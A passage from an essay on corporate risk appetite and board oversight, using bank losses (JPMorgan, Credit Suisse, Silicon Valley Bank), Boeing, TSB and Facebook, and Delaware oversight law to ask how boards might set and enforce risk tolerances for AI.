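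Banks also have examiners who can see their books, read board minutes and impose penalties. Because examiners visit many banks, they can notice that one bank's limits are unusually loose or that several banks are exposed to the same danger, which no single board could see. AI developers have some outside scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission request documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. But testing a model is different from following a board's decisions year after year, as bank supervisors do.

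Governments could appoint examiners much sooner than anyone could compile a reliable record of rare disasters. The examiners would need technical knowledge and legal access, and they would still have to judge whether a developer's tests were any good. But they could check whether directors saw the test results before a model's release, or whether managers exceeded a limit without telling the board, even if nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe.

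## Banks that failed or lost billions despite a risk appetite

Three large banks exceeded their own limits for months or years before they lost billions of dollars. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on a single client in 2021, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. Staff at all three measured the risk and recorded the breaches, and investigators have since reconstructed who knew. Their inquiries are most useful for showing how the banks responded to the breaches, which published standards and surveys of directors cannot show.

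### JPMorgan: a new model halves the reported risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had the job of managing the bank's spare cash at low risk. It also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. According to the magazine Financial Advisor, London trader Bruno Iksil earned the nickname "London Whale" because his positions were very big, and the bank could not easily get out of them.

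The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) traced the breaches in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The office had a limit of $95 million on its value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in 20. In January 2012 it exceeded that limit and pushed the whole bank over a separate bank-wide limit, which the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved raising temporarily. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model for calculating value at risk, and the reported figure fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This put the office back within its limit, although its positions were as risky as before. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various limits in the first four months of the year, while the derivatives portfolio roughly tripled.

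JPMorgan switched to the new risk model just as the old one was restricting its traders, and it switched back in May, when it disclosed the losses. The old model might have been too pessimistic, which would have been a good reason to replace it. Anyone who followed only the reported figure in February, though, would have thought the office had become much safer.

In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase released separate reviews by its managers and by a committee of its board. The bank told investors that the directors agreed with the substance of the managers' findings and had recommended changes to the board's own oversight of risk. The board said that nobody had escalated the dangers in the portfolio. It halved Dimon's pay, but its committee concluded that practices had not fallen "below the standard required of directors", Fortune (2013) reported. Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US Securities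 and Exchange Commission, told the magazine that using outside law firms did not make such reviews less biased if JPMorgan employees directed them.

### Credit Suisse: a limit that everyone could see

Archegos Capital Management invested Bill Hwang's personal fortune. Its swaps with Credit Suisse were contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on a set of shares and Archegos paid the bank any losses. The bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay.

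Until 2019, Archegos posted margin averaging 20% of the value of its swaps, and the swaps never breached Credit Suisse's limit. Then Archegos pointed out that another bank required less, and Credit Suisse cut the margin to 7.5%. The margin was also a fixed sum, so it protected the bank less as the shares rose. If Archegos posted $7.5 million on a $100 million position and the shares doubled, the bank would pay out the $100 million gain and hold the same $7.5 million against a $200 million position. A 3.75% fall in the shares would then use up the margin.

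The bank had two main limits on what it could lose if Archegos defaulted. One capped its "potential exposure", an estimate that leaves out the worst 5% of cases, at $20 million. The other capped its loss in an imagined market crash at $250 million. The law firm Paul, Weiss interviewed more than 80 people and recorded the breaches in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021):

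| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | More than $200 million | $20 million |
| July 2020 | Loss in a severe crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Nearly $530 million | $20 million |
| September 2020 | Loss in a "Bad Week" | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

The exposure appears to fall in September because the trading side had persuaded the risk department to use a milder scenario. The trading side argued that Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. Even under the milder scenario, Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. Staff also paid little attention to the potential exposure figures, because the bank had changed how it calculated them in January 2020 and many people no longer believed them.

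The bank could demand more margin from Archegos at three days' notice, but its managers were afraid of losing the client. In early 2021 the risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating while raising its limits to $50 million and $500 million. The bank's guidance for clients with the new rating was a maximum potential exposure of $10 million. When risk staff suggested asking for another $1 billion, the trading side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Other staff had calculated that the rules the bank already applied to Archegos's ordinary share account would require a further $3 billion. Investigators found no evidence that the head of the unit responsible, who had previously been a salesman to Archegos, told the risk department about that figure.

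The directors had tried to prevent something like this. In March 2020 another fund, Malachite, had defaulted and cost the bank $214 million, after bringing in $6.9 million in total. The board demanded an investigation and received regular updates on the fixes, which included a new committee of senior managers to examine clients who brought a lot of risk for little revenue. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, but set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not discuss them again for nearly six months. In March 2021 it agreed to ask Archegos for $250 million if talks on better terms made no progress. Over the next two weeks the bank returned $2.4 billion in margin at Archegos's request.

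The shares Archegos had bet on fell sharply in the week of 22 March. On the evening of 24 March, the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer heard about the problem for the first time either could recall. Archegos defaulted two days later. According to the Credit Suisse report, there is no evidence that anyone on the committee had warned more senior executives or the board. The bank lost 22 times its original limit on potential losses from Archegos in a market crash.

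### Silicon Valley Bank: the wrong measure in the board's statement

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as their deposits grew. It put most of this money into long-term bonds and similar securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year would sell for about $76 if new bonds paid 4.5%. Most of the deposits were also uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

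The bank measured this danger by estimating how far the present value of its assets, minus that of its liabilities, would fall if rates jumped. It had limits on that fall and breached them on and off from 2017. But the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of a review published in April 2023, found that the board's risk appetite statement left this measure out. For interest rates, the statement covered only the bank's income over the next 12 months, and only in a scenario where rates gradually fell by one percentage point. The directors had approved a precise, measurable limit, but it did not cover the risk that ruined the bank after rates rose rapidly in 2022.

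Reports of the breaches went to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that managers had told the full board. In April 2022 the bank dealt with the breach by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This made the deposits look like a better match for the long-term bonds but did not reduce the risk. Around the same time, the bank began selling its protection against rising rates, because managers had become more worried that falling rates would hurt income. Rates kept rising and the breach returned.

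Much the same happened with cash. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis, and by the end of August it was about $18 billion short over a 30-day period. In October it changed some of the test's assumptions, which lowered the amount it needed to pass by roughly $13 billion. Managers' intentions are unclear from the records, but the bank made these changes when the shortfalls were severe.

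The chief risk officer left in April 2022, partly because both supervisors and the bank had concluded that the officer lacked the experience for such a large institution. The bank took until December to find a replacement. The breaches had begun years earlier, so the vacancy did not cause them, but for most of the year in which rates rose fastest, the bank lacked the person who should have challenged the new assumptions. A committee of senior risk officers filled in, and many of them were new too.

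Managers did not properly explain the cash problem to the board until November 2022, but the Federal Reserve also blames the directors for failing to hold managers to account. One director told supervisors that controls always lag growth. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, the day regulators closed it.

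Examiners also noted the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but never made them the subject of a formal finding, partly because the bank was so profitable. Weak governance was visible long before the financial damage, which supports the European view that supervisors should act on it early. But the bank also had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and had often treated them as a compliance exercise, which fits Michael Power's complaint about paperwork. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a second inquiry by the central bank's internal watchdog, likewise found that managers emphasised growth over controls and that the bank had removed its protection against rising rates.

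### What happened after a breach

At the imaginary payment company, crossing a limit halts software releases, but at Credit Suisse it led managers to debate whether the figure was reliable, whether the client would object and whether a different scenario might be fairer. These were reasonable questions, but the debate lasted for most of a year while the positions grew. Research on delegation warns against letting limits be negotiated in this way. After the loss, Credit Suisse imposed strict deadlines for ending breaches, and its investigators recommended that it "treat limits as limits".

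All three banks also changed how they measured a risk while it was over a limit. A board would be unwise to ban such changes, because staff may ignore a limit they think is poorly calculated, as Credit Suisse's staff did with one of theirs. But it could require managers to report the old and new figures side by side for several months, and to follow the stricter one until somebody with no stake in the result had approved the change. This would sometimes leave a company using a worse model for a while, which is a fairly small drawback. The rule would matter more for AI, because companies could defend many more ways of revising the measurement.

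Better reporting lines might have helped at Credit Suisse, where warnings stopped below the board, but at Silicon Valley Bank warnings reached a committee of directors and little changed. More reports do not always help either. Senior staff at Credit Suisse said they received so much data that they struggled to digest it, and its risk committees saw figures that were four to six weeks old. A short notice that one client was at 26 times its limit would have been harder to overlook.

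Pay incentives made breaches easier to tolerate. Silicon Valley Bank based its senior managers' bonuses on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk. At Credit Suisse, the trading side was trying to earn more from Archegos. Bloomberg reports that after the loss the bank dismissed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, a little over 1% of the loss. Such penalties can hurt the individuals and may deter others, but staff who expect a client to survive may give them little thought.

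A committee of directors commissioned the report on Archegos, and JPMorgan's directors reviewed their own conduct. Both inquiries concluded that the bad news had not reached the board, which is the most comfortable finding for directors. The finding could still be true, and the Archegos report contains plenty that embarrassed the bank. But the outside inquiry into Silicon Valley Bank found that the directors had failed in their own duties, as well as that managers had told the full board too little. Outsiders might have been as critical of the other two boards.

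### What inquiries into failures leave out

Inquiries follow failures and large losses, so they leave out the cases where a trader reached a limit and stopped. They therefore cannot show how often limits work, or even whether ignoring them makes a bank more likely to fail.

Investigators who study only failed banks cannot tell whether ignoring risk limits made failure more likely. Suppose 100 of 200 banks let staff ignore limits, and six of them fail, compared with two of the 100 stricter banks. In this case, ignoring limits triples the risk. Now suppose 150 of the 200 banks let staff ignore limits, and 4% of each group fails. Six lax banks and two strict ones fail again, but ignoring limits made no difference. In both cases, the investigators would find that six of the eight failed banks had ignored their limits.

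Credit Suisse listed Archegos among the clients that were over their potential exposure limits, and presumably most of the others never defaulted. A manager who had seen many breaches end harmlessly had some reason to expect the same again. A Federal Reserve report from June 2022 listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses on securities relative to their capital. Silicon Valley Bank was on the list, but some smaller banks ranked above it. An inquiry into one bank's failure does not show whether those other banks were keeping to their limits.

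Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators know which warning mattered and can trace it through millions of documents, while managers at the time had to sort through many. This excuse is weaker for Archegos than for most cases, because by February 2021 it was the largest client in its part of the business and had the largest breaches. Bloomberg also notes that Archegos cost Credit Suisse far more than it cost the Wall Street banks that also dealt with it. That suggests Credit Suisse's own decisions were partly to blame, although it doesn't prove that the other banks were following their limits.

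### Comparing firms that faced the same shock

A better test would compare banks that did well with banks that did badly in the same crisis. Supervisors from five countries attempted this in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). They sent a questionnaire to 11 of the largest banks and securities firms, some of which had lost far more than others. They also met the firms' senior managers in November 2007, a few months after the market for American mortgage securities seized up.

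Firms that avoided the worst problems kept to their limits more strictly as conditions changed. At some firms with larger unexpected losses, limits on the size of the balance sheet "may have been freely exceeded". The contrast was clearer in lending to heavily indebted companies, where some firms ignored their limits as contracts came to offer lenders less protection, while others with the same information cut back.

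The two groups also differed in how early senior executives heard about concerns. At some firms, managers raised their worries about mortgages with senior executives as early as the summer of 2006, which left up to a year to sell or insure the riskiest holdings while this was still cheap. At others, senior executives did not discuss the problem until 2007, when it was already becoming too late. In some firms, the hierarchy filtered information on its way up, so it arrived late or distorted.

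The more successful firms used several measures of risk with different assumptions, and could change those assumptions quickly. Firms that did badly tended to depend on particular measures that nobody challenged. Some wrongly assumed that new mortgage securities with the highest credit rating would be as stable as company bonds with the same rating. This complicates the lesson from JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, because a firm that refused to revise its models would also have done badly in 2007. The better firms revised their models to reflect worsening markets, whereas the two banks made revisions that lowered their reported risk.

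Two popular explanations, that risk managers lacked independence and that pay created bad incentives, have less support. The supervisors did not find that risk managers lacked independence at any of the firms. They did find that risk managers dealt more with the people running the business at the firms that performed well. Close contact can also go wrong, as it did at Credit Suisse, where risk staff came to repeat the trading side's arguments. The Senior Supervisors Group says that a number of firms had reason to question their pay incentives, but it does not report that the better firms paid people differently.

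This is only a partial control. Eleven firms is a small sample, and the supervisors already knew which firms had lost the most when they judged how well each was managed. That knowledge could easily have made the same habits look prudent at one firm and careless at another. The Senior Supervisors Group also warned that it had finished its analysis before the turmoil was over. Ten days after it published the results, the investment bank Bear Stearns agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan to avoid collapse, and much worse followed that autumn. Some firms that looked well run at the end of 2007 may not have looked that way a year later.

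Even so, in the comparison, firms that faced the same shock differed in how strictly they kept to their limits. This makes it less likely that ignored limits are just something investigators notice after every disaster. But the comparison is mostly about senior managers and has little on directors, so it is better evidence for enforcing limits than for having a board set them.

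## Technology crises and what courts ask of directors

Inquiries into failed banks mostly focus on traders and risk managers, but shareholders who sue over a disaster have to show what the directors did. Regulators sometimes reconstruct a board's decisions in similar detail. Three technology failures left useful records of what boards did: the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a failed change of computer systems at the British bank TSB, and Facebook's loss of control over its users' data.

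### Boeing: no regular reports on safety

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157. In both cases a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

Boeing's shareholders sued the directors, using minutes, emails and other records they had obtained from the company. Delaware's main business court assumed the shareholders' allegations were true to decide whether the case could go ahead, but the allegations were never tested at trial (Zurn 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

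The shareholders alleged that no committee of the board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk but concentrated on financial risk. Managers chose when to tell directors about safety, and often did so in reports on production. No procedure required them to pass on safety complaints from staff. After the first crash, the chief executive assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. The directors held their first conference call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

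A director without engineering training could have asked which single faults might crash the aircraft and how fast the pilots would have to react. Boeing had some of the answer. A congressional inquiry later found that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

A risk tolerance stated by the board would probably not have helped before the first crash, because aviation already had a precise one. Certification rules require that a failure that would destroy an aircraft be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. But Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS fault within seconds, so it classed the fault as less than catastrophic and held it to a weaker standard. The board could have adopted the one-in-a-billion figure and still believed that the 737 MAX complied.

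After the first crash, a tolerance could have mattered much more. In December 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of about 4,800. If each aircraft flew 75,000 hours, that would be one crash in 24 million hours, or about 40 times the rate the rules allow. If Boeing's board had required managers to report any new estimate above the tolerance to it, and to recommend grounding the aircraft unless they could justify waiting, the directors would have had a clear decision to make during the 132 days between the crashes.

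Boeing's directors might still have made the wrong decision. The FAA knew its own estimate of the risk, but it reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. If the directors had asked the FAA for a second opinion, it would have reassured them.

### TSB: a board that asked and accepted the answers

TSB's directors received far more information. The bank had about 5.2 million customers and used computer systems belonging to Lloyds, which had owned it until 2014. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's system, which its subsidiary SABIS would build and run. TSB could have stayed on the Lloyds systems until 2024. Once it moved its customers' data, it would have no practical way back.

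The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that fined TSB, describes the bank's elaborate controls in its *Final Notice* (2022). They included a board-approved risk appetite, three lines of defence (an older name for the three lines model) and more than 40 reports from outside consultants. But TSB chose a launch date first and planned backwards from it. Managers later admitted they had based the date on "very little information" and used it to make staff and suppliers work faster.

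| Step | First plan | Plan of October 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff finish testing whether each function works | March 2017 | December 2017 | April 2018 |
| Tests of speed, capacity and recovery from failure | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests by March 2018 | Mid-April 2018 |
| A separate round repeating earlier tests on the later software | None | January 2018 | Never held |
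| Transfer of customers' data | 5 November 2017 | 15 March 2018 at the earliest | 20–22 April 2018 |

Staff finished testing the system's functions about 13 months late, but TSB launched it less than six months late. That cut the planned gap between finishing these tests and launching from seven months to three weeks at most.

The directors could have noticed this in October 2017, when they approved the revised plan. A month earlier, an outside consultancy had calculated that, at the recent rate of progress, staff would not pass all the tests until May 2018, or until the end of February if TSB dropped some. The new plan assumed that they would get through almost all of a similarly reduced list by Christmas. A director could have asked why the work would suddenly go faster. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the board did not challenge the plan enough at that meeting, although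 it asked harder questions in January.

The plan also contained 15 guiding principles meant to keep the move safe. By January 2018 risk staff were warning that an April launch would make three of them difficult to follow. TSB would have to run more work in parallel, start dress rehearsals before it had completed a clean trial transfer of the data, and skip the separate round of repeat tests.

One director did ask whether the programme had kept to its principles. Managers answered on 10 April with a paper that acknowledged the departures. The board asked them for an overall assessment of whether the testing was adequate, and they said they would provide it on 18 April, the day of the final decision. At the same meeting, the directors agreed to give Lloyds notice of the move. This ended TSB's main alternative, running a copy of the old system, before the board had the assessment of the tests.

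The main memo for 18 April ran to 972 pages. Four of the 12 signed statements of readiness were unfinished, and eight essential functions still had to pass their tests or get a workaround. The directors approved the move on condition that managers settled these points, and a sub-committee gave final approval over the next few days.

TSB transferred the data successfully, but many customers could not use their accounts. Online sessions switched between the system's two data centres and failed. Customers then turned to the telephone lines and branches, which could not handle the demand. The disruption affected all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months.

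TSB had planned to test both data centres running together. In the weeks before the launch, its IT department accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The department saw no risk in this, so it did not record the decision or take it to the committee responsible. One of the directors at the time said that, if investigators were right about the testing, the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board", according to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019).

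TSB's board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm concluded that the directors had asked "a number of pertinent questions" but had missed some "common sense challenges" (Credit Strategy, *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*). TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the report, citing nine successful rehearsals and partial launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. It said that nothing the directors saw suggested customers would suffer in this way.

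The assurances were weaker than they looked. SABIS wrote on 5 April that it was confident in the system, although some tests were unfinished. It also relied on statements from its suppliers, which the Prudential Regulation Authority described as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". TSB did not check whether SABIS had examined those statements critically. The directors could have asked which assurances described completed work and who outside SABIS had verified it.

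TSB had also worked out that losing its critical suppliers' services for more than 24 hours would seriously harm the business. But a limit on outages takes effect only after the launch. Before an irreversible decision, a board also needs a limit on how much evidence can be missing. The guiding principles came close to setting such a limit, but nothing happened automatically when managers departed from them.

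Suppose the board had decided in October that breaking any principle would postpone the launch to the next available date unless the directors voted otherwise. TSB had a reserve date in May, and the regulator thought missing it would mean waiting until at least August. TSB also believed it had to move by June to keep its method of calculating capital, so the directors might have voted to go ahead anyway. But they would have had to decide openly that the launch date mattered more than the missing tests. Even with the rule, they would not have learned about the second data centre, because the people who knew about it did not consider it a risk.

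### Facebook: a limit the board could not choose

Facebook's directors had no right to decide how much unauthorised data sharing to accept. Under a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, the company had to get users' permission before sharing their data. In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through a personality quiz. Most of these users were friends of people who had taken the quiz and had never taken it themselves. The FTC found that Facebook had violated the agreement and fined it $5 billion in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2025).

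Shareholders accused Facebook's directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations, and of agreeing to too large a fine to protect the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from personal liability. The case went to trial in July 2025, after the company had renamed itself Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the two sides settled for $190 million after one day of testimony. The shareholders originally sought at least $7 billion, or $8 billion according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*.

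The company received $190 million from insurers. It also agreed to monitor privacy more strictly, protect employees who report privacy failures, and adopt a code of conduct for directors (Insurance Journal, 2025). The court's approval was reported in April 2026. Because of the settlement, Zuckerberg did not have to testify and no judge decided what the directors had known.

Whatever Facebook's directors knew, they could have asked how many outside apps could collect data from people who had not agreed to it, and how the company would find out if a developer passed the data on. Asking for independent assurance might not have been enough. The 2012 agreement already required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years. PwC found the controls effective in its assessment for 2015 to 2017, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the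 data.

A privacy limit in a risk appetite statement would have added little, since the company already had a legal obligation and failed to meet it. A limit on reporting delays might have been more useful, such as a rule that managers must tell the board within a week of learning that an outsider has misused data on more than 100,000 people.

### What the duty of oversight requires

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts usually decide what directors owe to the company. The duty of oversight requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. It comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the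 company's compliance with the law. He also warned that shareholders would find it very hard to win a claim that directors had failed to do so.

In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can fail altogether to set up a reporting and control system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

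Courts dismissed nearly all oversight claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people had died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to the shareholders, managers had received positive tests for listeria in earlier years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such results.

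Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had regularly briefed the directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that neither was a substitute for the board's own effort to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing. The FAA's approval of the aircraft did not mean the directors had a way of monitoring safety, and occasional remarks from managers were not a reporting system. The shareholders had also adequately alleged that the directors ignored a serious warning after the first crash. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the ruling in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, according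 to JD Supra, so no court found that they had broken the law.

For the payment company that accepts four hours of outage a year, a Delaware court might ask whether reliability was central to the business, whether directors received the outage figures, and what they did when the company exceeded its limit. It would be very unlikely to ask whether the limit should have been two hours.

### Why the courts leave lawful risks to the board

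The courts explained their reluctance in a 2009 case about Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on securities backed by risky American mortgages. Because Citigroup had a board committee for risk, its shareholders argued mainly that the directors had ignored many public signs of trouble, such as falling house prices and the collapse of other mortgage lenders.

The judge, William Chandler, dismissed the oversight claims. The warnings showed that the market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law. In his view, the duty of oversight did not make directors personally liable for "failure to predict the future and to properly evaluate business risk". Companies earn profits by taking risks, and a judge who already knows that an investment failed could easily mistake a reasonable gamble for a reckless one. Chandler let the shareholders pursue a different claim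 over the chief executive's departure package, which was worth about $68 million.

Delaware law presses boards to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings, but courts do not review how much lawful risk boards accept. A bank's board may decide to risk losing $3 billion or $10 billion in a recession, and courts will generally respect either choice if the directors were reasonably informed and acted in good faith.

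Directors cannot treat lawbreaking like other business risks, even when it is profitable. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company that lost 29 miners in an explosion, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The company in Rittenberg and Martens's guide ignored safety rules because the fines were cheaper than compliance, and Delaware directors could not lawfully adopt that policy. Zero tolerance for deliberate violations is in effect part of every Delaware company's risk appetite, whether or not the board writes it down.

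The boundary between the two kinds of risk is not always clear. Boeing's directors could have described the aircraft's design as a business decision, just as Citigroup's directors described their investments. The cases differ partly because safety was central to Boeing's business and heavily regulated, and partly because the shareholders accused Boeing's directors of having no system for monitoring it, while Citigroup's directors had a system and judged the risk badly. If Boeing's board had received monthly safety reports, discussed them seriously and kept the aircraft flying, the shareholders' case would have been much harder to win.

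### How the duty might apply to AI

None of these rulings concerned AI, so for now lawyers have to argue by analogy. A court might not regard AI as a central risk for a retailer that uses a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, but it probably would for a hospital group that uses AI to diagnose patients. The argument is even stronger for an AI developer that earns nearly all its revenue from its models, as Blue Bell did from ice cream. If the developer's directors had no regular reports on whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, they would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors.

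Suppose directors receive every test result, spend a day discussing them, and release a model they believe has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If no law forbids the release, the Citigroup ruling suggests that shareholders would have great difficulty holding them liable. The duty of oversight would have ensured that the directors knew the risk, but it would not have stopped them from accepting it on everyone else's behalf.

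Legislatures could change this without rewriting company law. If a statute required developers to keep certain risks below a stated level, or to follow the safety limits they had published, knowingly exceeding a limit would be illegal. Directors who ignored reports of it would be in a position closer to that of Facebook's directors than Citigroup's.

Oversight suits are also a poor fit for AI because damages depend on the harm to the company, not to the public. Shareholders bring these derivative suits on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. The families of people killed in the Boeing crashes had to bring separate claims. An AI disaster that killed many people but cost the developer little would support only a small derivative claim, and one large enough to bankrupt the developer might leave its shareholders little reason to sue.

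The duty might discourage precise limits. A board that sets a four-hour tolerance for outages and does nothing when one lasts six hours has created evidence against itself. A cautious lawyer might recommend declaring a "low appetite" for outages instead, because the board could then argue about what it meant. The risk is easy to exaggerate, because courts look for conscious neglect, and directors who allow a limit to be exceeded after discussing it and recording their reasons have a good defence. But a board that does not intend to respond to breaches would be safer setting no numerical limits.

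### Better oversight or more paperwork?

People who favour liability argue that it puts neglected subjects on the board's agenda. After courts criticised Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards for having no safety committee, directors of other companies had an obvious reason to set one up. The threat of a suit also helps a company's risk managers, because a director who might have to explain ignoring a warning has more reason to listen to it. Suits can also bring specific reforms, as when Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsman for employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

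Sceptics reply that the easiest protection against a lawsuit is to keep good records. After the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal reminded directors to oversee critical safety risks. It added that, for litigation purposes, it was perhaps even more important to document these efforts in a form the company could show to shareholders (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, 2021). This is sensible legal advice, but a board could follow it by adding a safety item to every agenda without learning anything about the risks.

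Delaware may have strengthened this incentive in March 2025, when it limited the company records that shareholders can usually demand before suing. They can still get minutes and papers sent to the board, but emails, which were an important part of the case against Boeing's directors, are now harder to get. Shareholders are therefore less likely to find out when a board with polished minutes has had little real discussion.

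Both views are partly right. TSB's 972-page memo did not make the directors' decision a good one. But nobody recorded the decision to test only one data centre, and a rule requiring staff to document every departure from the test plan might have brought it to someone's attention. Records are useful when people have to write them before a decision and someone else checks them.

A company can still have serious safety failures after its board sets up the structure that courts look for. Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in August 2019, after the crashes and two years before the court's ruling. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. Nobody died, and one accident cannot show that the committee made no difference.

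The penalties may also be too weak to affect directors' decisions much. Insurers paid the settlements at both Boeing and Meta, so directors had more to fear from publicity and cross-examination than from losing their own money. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), the Meta suit was the first oversight claim of its kind to reach trial, 29 years after the Caremark ruling.

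British regulators acted more directly against TSB, fining the bank a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, about £82,000, in part because he had not properly considered whether to investigate further before assuring the board that SABIS was ready, according to another Bank of England news release. The regulator did not have to prove bad faith or wait for shareholders to sue. The fine was small for a senior banker, but because it fell on the person who gave the assurance, it may lead other executives to check test results before giving similar assurances.

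## Setting tolerances for AI that a company uses

An executive's assurance is easier to check if the board has decided in advance which test results it would accept. Boards can often do this for AI that their company uses, because its mistakes, unlike catastrophes, are frequent enough to count and the company is usually legally responsible for them. In *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, an article for NACD members, Petro uses health care to argue that boards should define their appetite for this risk explicitly. He considers decisions about an AI system's accuracy to be governance choices, even though they can look technical, because they affect people, operating costs and the company's reputation.

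### Choosing between two settings

Suppose a hospital group uses AI to screen 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. The software gives each person a score, and the group chooses the score above which it calls people back for more tests. With a low threshold (setting A), the software finds 95% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy. With a higher threshold (setting B), it finds 90% of the ill and clears 97% of the healthy.

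| Per 10,000 people screened | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 95 | 90 |
| Ill people missed | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms | 990 | 297 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 1 in 11 | About 1 in 4 |
| Share of all people classified correctly | 90% | 97% |

A board that required "at least 95% accuracy" would rule out setting A, which finds more of the ill people. A system that classified everyone as healthy would meet the requirement, with 99% accuracy, but find none of the ill people.

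Moving from B to A finds five more ill people and raises 693 more false alarms, or about 139 for each extra person found. If the disease is fatal unless doctors catch it early, and the follow-up is a $50 blood test, each extra case costs about $7,000 to find, and most people would choose A. But if the follow-up is a biopsy that seriously injures one person in 200, A would injure three or four more healthy people to find five more ill ones, and the board might prefer B. Engineers can supply the figures in the table, but they have no special authority to weigh a missed illness against an injury. Doctors know more about both, and the hospital should probably ask patients too, since they will bear the harm under either setting.

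In the blood test case, the board could set a tolerance of missing at most 7% of ill people, which permits A and rules out B. In the biopsy case, it could allow at most 400 false alarms per 10,000 people, which permits B and rules out A. If the directors wanted both tolerances, neither setting would pass. They would have to pay for better software, have doctors review the alarms before ordering biopsies, or openly relax one tolerance.

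### Finding the cases the system missed

The hospital can count false alarms within weeks because everyone it calls back has another test. Missed cases are harder to count because people the system clears go home, and some will learn they are ill a year later at a different hospital. Rechecking a sample of cleared people would be very inefficient, since under setting A the hospital would have to retest about 1,800 of them to find one missed case.

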